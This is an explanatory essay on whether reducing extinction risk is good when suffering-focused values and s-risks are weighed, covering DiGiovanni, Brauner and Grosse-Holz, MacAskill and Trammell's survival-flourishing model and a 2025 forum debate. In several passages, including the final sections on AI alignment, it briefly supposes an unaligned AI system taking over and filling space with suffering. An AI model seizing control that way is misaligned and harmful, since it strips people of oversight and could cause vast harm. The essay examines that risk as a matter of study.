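This is a good reason to think that a good future is much more likely than a terrible one. It is weaker evidence of how bad a terrible future would be. A civilisation that used many tools capable of suffering, and was indifferent to their suffering, could do great harm even if it had no sadists.

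### Why the good may be harder to achieve

In a critique of the article, DiGiovanni accepts that future people will probably be better informed than we are but doubts that this makes the future good. The values that spread furthest through space may be those that favour spreading life, whatever that life is like. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to grow enormously.

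DiGiovanni also points to a tension in many optimists' views. They often hold that value is complex, so that a world with happiness but no freedom, friendship or knowledge would fall far short of what is possible. Suffering seems much simpler, since a world that contains only intense pain is already terrible. If a good future needs five ingredients and each has an independent 70 per cent chance, all five are present only 17 per cent of the time. If 17 per cent replaces the 60 per cent in the worked model, survival is slightly bad even for a classical utilitarian. But this treats a future with four of the five ingredients as worthless, which few people would accept.

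Wild animals could matter more than any of this. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected amount is one extra Earth's worth of wild animals, enough to cancel out whatever humans might do for animals on Earth.

### What happens if humans are gone

In the worked model, extinction has a value of zero, but if humans died out, space might instead be settled by aliens or by a successor species on Earth, a possibility Tomasik considered. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that these beings' values would probably be further from ours than our descendants' would be. Somebody who expects human settlement to be bad should therefore expect settlement by these other beings to be worse, which makes human survival look better by comparison.

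DiGiovanni gives a general form of the comparison that Tomasik made. If others would settle space with probability $p$ after human extinction, and would cause $x$ times as much suffering as humans, then human survival reduces suffering only if

$$x > \frac{1}{p}.$$

The others must be at least twice as bad if $p$ is 50 per cent, and at least ten times as bad if it is 10 per cent, as Tomasik guesses. The true thresholds are a little higher, because a species that set out millions of years later would reach less of space. Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, so there is almost no evidence about $x$.

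Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimated this effect by assuming a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, and that people would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad. They also guessed that future people will spend 40 times as much on helping others as on harming them. On these assumptions, efforts to do harm use 2.5 per cent of the total and efforts to relieve existing suffering use about 5 per cent, so survival reduces suffering on balance.

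DiGiovanni accepted every step except the ratio of 40 to 1, and thought no one should assume more than 10 to 1, because people who mean to help may do so by creating more life. At 10 to 1, the harm is 10 per cent and the relief is 4.5 per cent. The result changes sign at 21 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their own inputs wild guesses, and no one has evidence that could distinguish 21 from 10 or 40.

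They were more cautious about the option value of leaving the decision to wiser descendants. In one of their examples, good and indifferent people are equally likely to be in charge, and we are equally likely to hold a suffering-focused or a balanced moral view on reflection. On the suffering-focused view, settling space is worth −100 if indifferent people are in charge and −10 if good people are. On the balanced view, the values are −5 and 100. The average is −3.75. If good people would refuse to settle space when the suffering-focused view is right, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent people would settle space anyway. Rozendal likewise concluded that option value is neither clearly positive nor large.

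### Unoffsettable suffering and the kind of extinction

In the worked model, enough happiness can always make up for suffering as long as $w$ is finite. DiGiovanni argues that this has an appalling consequence, known as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has a large population whose lives are all wonderful and free of suffering. A second world with even more people in constant agony would be better, provided that it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Giving suffering a larger finite weight only increases the number of barely good lives required. Changing the weight avoids the conclusion only if it makes some suffering impossible to outweigh.

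Some later critics made a similar argument from self-interest. They suggested that even a perfectly rational person who cares only about their own pleasure and pain would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, no matter how much happiness followed. The usual reply, that human brains are bad at imagining enormous quantities of happiness, is true, but we are presumably no better at imagining the worst week of torture. On this view, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh suffering might rise without limit as the suffering approached a certain intensity, instead of growing in proportion to it.

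The same critics, five people new to the subject who wrote their reply as an exercise, also pointed out that the kind of extinction matters. If most wild animals have bad lives, a disaster that ended all animal life would stop their suffering, while a plague that killed only humans would let it continue and might increase it. They cite an estimate that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years of life each year through their effect on the environment. Whether this is good depends on whether insects have experiences and, if they do, what their lives are like.

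Most of those who had committed to arguing against the value of preventing extinction still thought preventing it was more likely to be good than bad. One gave only a 30 per cent chance that lowering extinction risk would be good if it had no other effects, but a 75 per cent chance that real measures to lower it would be good when taken together. The difference came mostly from AI alignment, which also reduces the risk of vast suffering.

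### The surviving-and-flourishing model

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simpler model to compare preventing extinction with improving the future. (The essay is also Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* collection.) They write the future's expected value as approximately

$$S \times F.$$

$S$, for surviving, is the probability that nothing this century fixes the future's value near zero. $F$, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future in that case, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Here, the best feasible future means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and "near zero" means within a tenth of a percentage point of zero.

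Suppose survival $S$ is 80 per cent and flourishing $F$ is 10 per cent. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 to the total, and one more point of flourishing adds 0.008. Removing all the risk to survival would add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as feasible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards a larger ratio, around 100.

They also guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. The US government values a life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of everyone in the country dying. There is no similar demand for good rules about distant galaxies. But they think progress on flourishing is also 10 to 100 times harder, which roughly cancels out the neglect. Taken literally, these figures put flourishing about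 a hundred times ahead of survival. They claim only that it is at least in the same range of priority, which is wise given how little anyone knows about the chances of progress.

The model is harder to apply to futures that are worse than nothing. MacAskill and Trammell assume that $F$ is positive, and a footnote in the *Supplement* assigns s-risks to $F$. The algebra still works if $F$ is negative, since raising $S$ then makes things worse, but the labels fit less well. An AI system that killed everyone and filled space with misery would count as "survival", because the resulting future would be far from zero in value.

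A single average also hides the risk of very bad futures, which matters most to people who worry about suffering. A future certain to be worth 0.1 has an $F$ of 10 per cent. So does a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −10. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight would still value the certain future at 0.1 but the gamble at −0.1. To use the model for s-risks, a person has to split $F$ into its good and bad parts, as the worked model does.

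In a note to the collection's opening essay, published by Forethought, MacAskill says that after allowing for moral uncertainty he would give bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. With the invented numbers above, these weights would make survival bad. At a $w$ of 10, survival is good only if the chance of the terrible future is below 0.6 per cent. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he suspects that work on great futures generally deserves priority over work on s-risks, though he is far from certain.

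### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Trammell also give an argument that connects extinction with bad institutions. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, $F$ is 19 per cent and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, $F$ is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent, so the average $F$ is 10 per cent.

If somebody then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is probably a badly run one. By Bayes' rule the probability is 95 per cent, since

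$$\frac{0.5\times0.38}{0.5\times0.38+0.5\times0.02}=0.95.$$

The expected $F$ of a rescued world is therefore only 1.9 per cent, and the rescue is worth about a fifth of the value estimated from the average.

A small change to the numbers would make preventing extinction harmful on average, even though humanity's future looks good on average. If $F$ is 22 per cent in the well-run world and −2 per cent in the badly run one, the average is still 10 per cent, but the expected $F$ of a rescued world is −0.8 per cent. The *Supplement* mentions this possibility, on the grounds that a world close to extinction may also be one where powerful groups threaten each other with astronomical suffering.

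The argument applies best to rescues that leave the world as badly run as before, such as building a bunker. A treaty that ends an arms race may save the world partly by making it better run, in which case the survivors' prospects would be better than those figures imply.

### The debate of March 2025

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, spent a week debating this choice. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked participants how much they agreed that the next available person or donation would do more good by lowering the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive. "Our" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth, so humanity's replacement by an AI system could count as survival. Participants marked their position on a scale and could explain it in a comment.

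Many supporters of preventing extinction favored it because it seemed more tractable. One thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and another thought extinction was one of very few events whose effects would certainly last. Tremlett shared these doubts and was also uneasy about steering the future, since a vision that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. OscarD expected preventing extinction to attract a much broader coalition.

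On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that ordinary people already have reason to fear extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity toward a better future. Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are preparing for a time when human-level AI is common.

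Some participants doubted that survival was good. One feared that people would treat digital minds as they treat livestock. Another thought that, on its present course, the far future would be bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. When asked why he didn't try to increase the risk, he said that doing so would break too many good rules, such as not lying and not killing.

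The forum's definition of extinction led people to interpret the question differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that work on AI risk mostly improves the future instead of preventing extinction as defined, because something intelligent would remain even if every human died. He saw future war as the main danger to all Earth-originating intelligence. William Kiely ignored the definition because he thought it changed the plain meaning of the question. Two people could therefore want the same AI research and vote at opposite ends of the scale. Peter Wildeford added that much practical work on catastrophes addresses many dangers, most of which would not kill everyone.

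That makes the thread a better guide to people's reasons than to how many people hold each view. A year later, Tremlett (2026) returned to the subject on the forum in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, inviting questions and criticism about Forethought's essays.

### Choosing without knowing which morality is right

A common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by giving each moral theory a probability, working out how good an action is according to each, and taking the probability-weighted average. DiGiovanni notes that this should push most people's $w$ above 1, because some reasonable theories give suffering more weight than happiness and hardly any give it less.

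Averaging runs into a serious problem when theories disagree about what a unit of value is. Suppose somebody gives equal probability to a $w$ of 1 and a $w$ of 10 in the worked model. Survival is worth 0.4 on the first theory and −1.4 on the second, so the average is −0.5. This assumes that both theories value the good future equally and that the second treats suffering as ten times worse. But the theories may instead agree about how bad suffering is, with the second giving happiness only a tenth of the weight. Every value in the second theory then shrinks by a factor of ten, so −1.4 becomes −0.14, and the average rises to +0.13, which makes survival good instead of bad even though the facts and probabilities are the same.

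The war doesn't have this problem because it is a loss on both theories. The loss is 0.3 on one and either 2.1 or 0.21 on the other, so the war is bad however the person combines them. When both theories give an effect the same sign, nobody has to decide how to compare their units. Preventing catastrophes that worsen the survivors' future is therefore a natural goal for people who can't agree about extinction.

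Two donors can use the same fact to cooperate. Suppose the first has a $w$ of 1 and the second has a $w$ of 10. A shelter would make extinction one percentage point less likely, and a treaty that costs the same would make the war one percentage point less likely. The shelter is worth 0.004 to the first donor and −0.014 to the second. The treaty is worth 0.003 to the first and 0.021 to the second. If the first donor pays for the treaty instead of the shelter, they lose only 0.001 by their own values, and the second donor gains 0.035. The second donor could easily make up for the first donor's loss, perhaps by contributing to something else the first one wants.

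### Working on shared risk factors

Teo Ajantaival, in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends working on shared risk factors such as conflict, partly for psychological reasons. Reducing s-risks is an abstract, endless task, and success would be invisible. Ajantaival therefore suggests setting positive goals that people can measure and complete, such as better cooperation or AI systems that fail safely. But a measurable goal can stop serving its purpose. A government might sign many agreements without trusting its rivals any more than before, so the measures need regular revision.

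Ajantaival also advises keeping many risk factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate one. This fits Baumann's guess that the factors are much more dangerous in combination. It is also practical, because the first improvements are usually easier than the last.

The drawback of working on common ground is that other people are often doing it already. Governments and charities spend far more on peace than anyone spends on s-risks, so an extra donation to peace work may achieve little. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that narrow projects against extinction tend to be more neglected but have smaller and less certain effects on peace and coordination. DiGiovanni, like Tomasik, thinks that people who mainly want more coordination should promote it directly.

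### Shelters, institutions and AI alignment

The forum user jackva objected to debating such trade-offs in public, partly because few projects clearly favour one side and partly because the debate could alienate potential allies. The concern about allies is reasonable. It is also true that much work on catastrophes doesn't clearly favour one side, but some measures differ a great deal. This table applies the worked model to effects of one percentage point, which are again invented.

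| Measure and assumed effect | Change in the future's expected value | Who should favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic shelter: extinction less likely | $0.006-0.002w$ | People with $w$ below 3 |
| Stronger institutions: extinction and the war both less likely | $0.007$ | Everyone |
| AI alignment: takeover less likely, if 4% of takeovers lead to a terrible future | $0.006+0.002w$ | Everyone |
| AI alignment: takeover less likely, if 1% of takeovers lead to a terrible future | $0.006-0.001w$ | People with $w$ below 6 |

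The first row's assumptions favor shelters. People who emerge from one would inherit a ruined world, and their prospects might resemble those after the war. The shelter's value would then be $0.005-0.004w$, which is positive only if $w$ is below 1.25. The value could be higher for recovery measures that also keep society stable, which Tomasik treats as an exception.

Another calculation, by several writers on the forum, shows how reducing the risk of extinction can raise the overall chance of astronomical suffering, even if the chance in each period stays the same. They assumed that extinction is 20 times as likely as astronomical suffering in each period and that both are permanent. If history continues until one of them happens, the chance that it ends in astronomical suffering is 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. Halving the extinction risk raises this to 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent, because humanity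 is then exposed to the risk of astronomical suffering for longer.

But the calculation leaves out the possibility of reaching lasting safety. If the chance of reaching it in each period equalled the original chance of extinction, halving the extinction risk would raise the chance of astronomical suffering only from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent. For people who worry about suffering, work that helps humanity become safe sooner therefore usefully complements work to prevent extinction.

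Stronger institutions do well in the table because the damage from the war grows with $w$ just as fast as the value of survival falls. This exact balance comes from the invented numbers. More generally, a measure can satisfy both sides if it improves the survivors' prospects enough to make up for the added risk of having survivors. It also has to strengthen the right institutions, such as courts that can stop a cruel leader, rather than make a secret police more efficient.

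Whether AI alignment work reduces expected suffering depends on whether an AI system that took over would be more likely than humans to fill space with suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would be, but DiGiovanni, considering suffering alone, very tentatively expected an unaligned system to cause slightly less of it than humans. If DiGiovanni is right, people with a very high $w$ should prefer research on how AI systems handle conflict and threats over general alignment work. People with a lower $w$ can support both.

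### When nobody can tell the sign

The largest objection to all this is that nobody knows whether a catastrophe makes terrible futures more or less likely. In the 2025 debate, one participant wrote "I genuinely have no idea", and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for someone who cares about everyone impartially.

Uncertainty alone is no obstacle to calculating an average. The objection is that a person may have no good reason to choose any particular probabilities, only a wide range that the evidence allows. Suppose the war could change the chance of a terrible future by anything from −1 to +3 percentage points, and that it still lowers the chance of a good one by 10. The long-term damage is then somewhere between

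$$0.1-0.1w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1+0.3w.$$

For a classical utilitarian, the range is 0 to 0.4, so the war is at best harmless. At a $w$ of 10, the range is −0.9 to 3.1, and we can't tell from it whether preventing the war reduces suffering in the long run. Using the midpoint, 1.1, to conclude that the war is bad would mean choosing another number without evidence.

The people with the strongest moral reason to care about s-risks therefore need the best evidence about how catastrophes affect these risks. MacAskill reports in the Forethought essay that the difficulty has led many people who work on s-risks to conclude that they are clueless. Research could narrow the range, for example by finding out whether governments that lose trust in each other after a disaster also neglect safety when they build powerful technology. Until then, a person at a $w$ of 10 who wants to prevent the war can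 confidently cite the billions of people it would kill, but must be much less confident about the suffering it might cause later.
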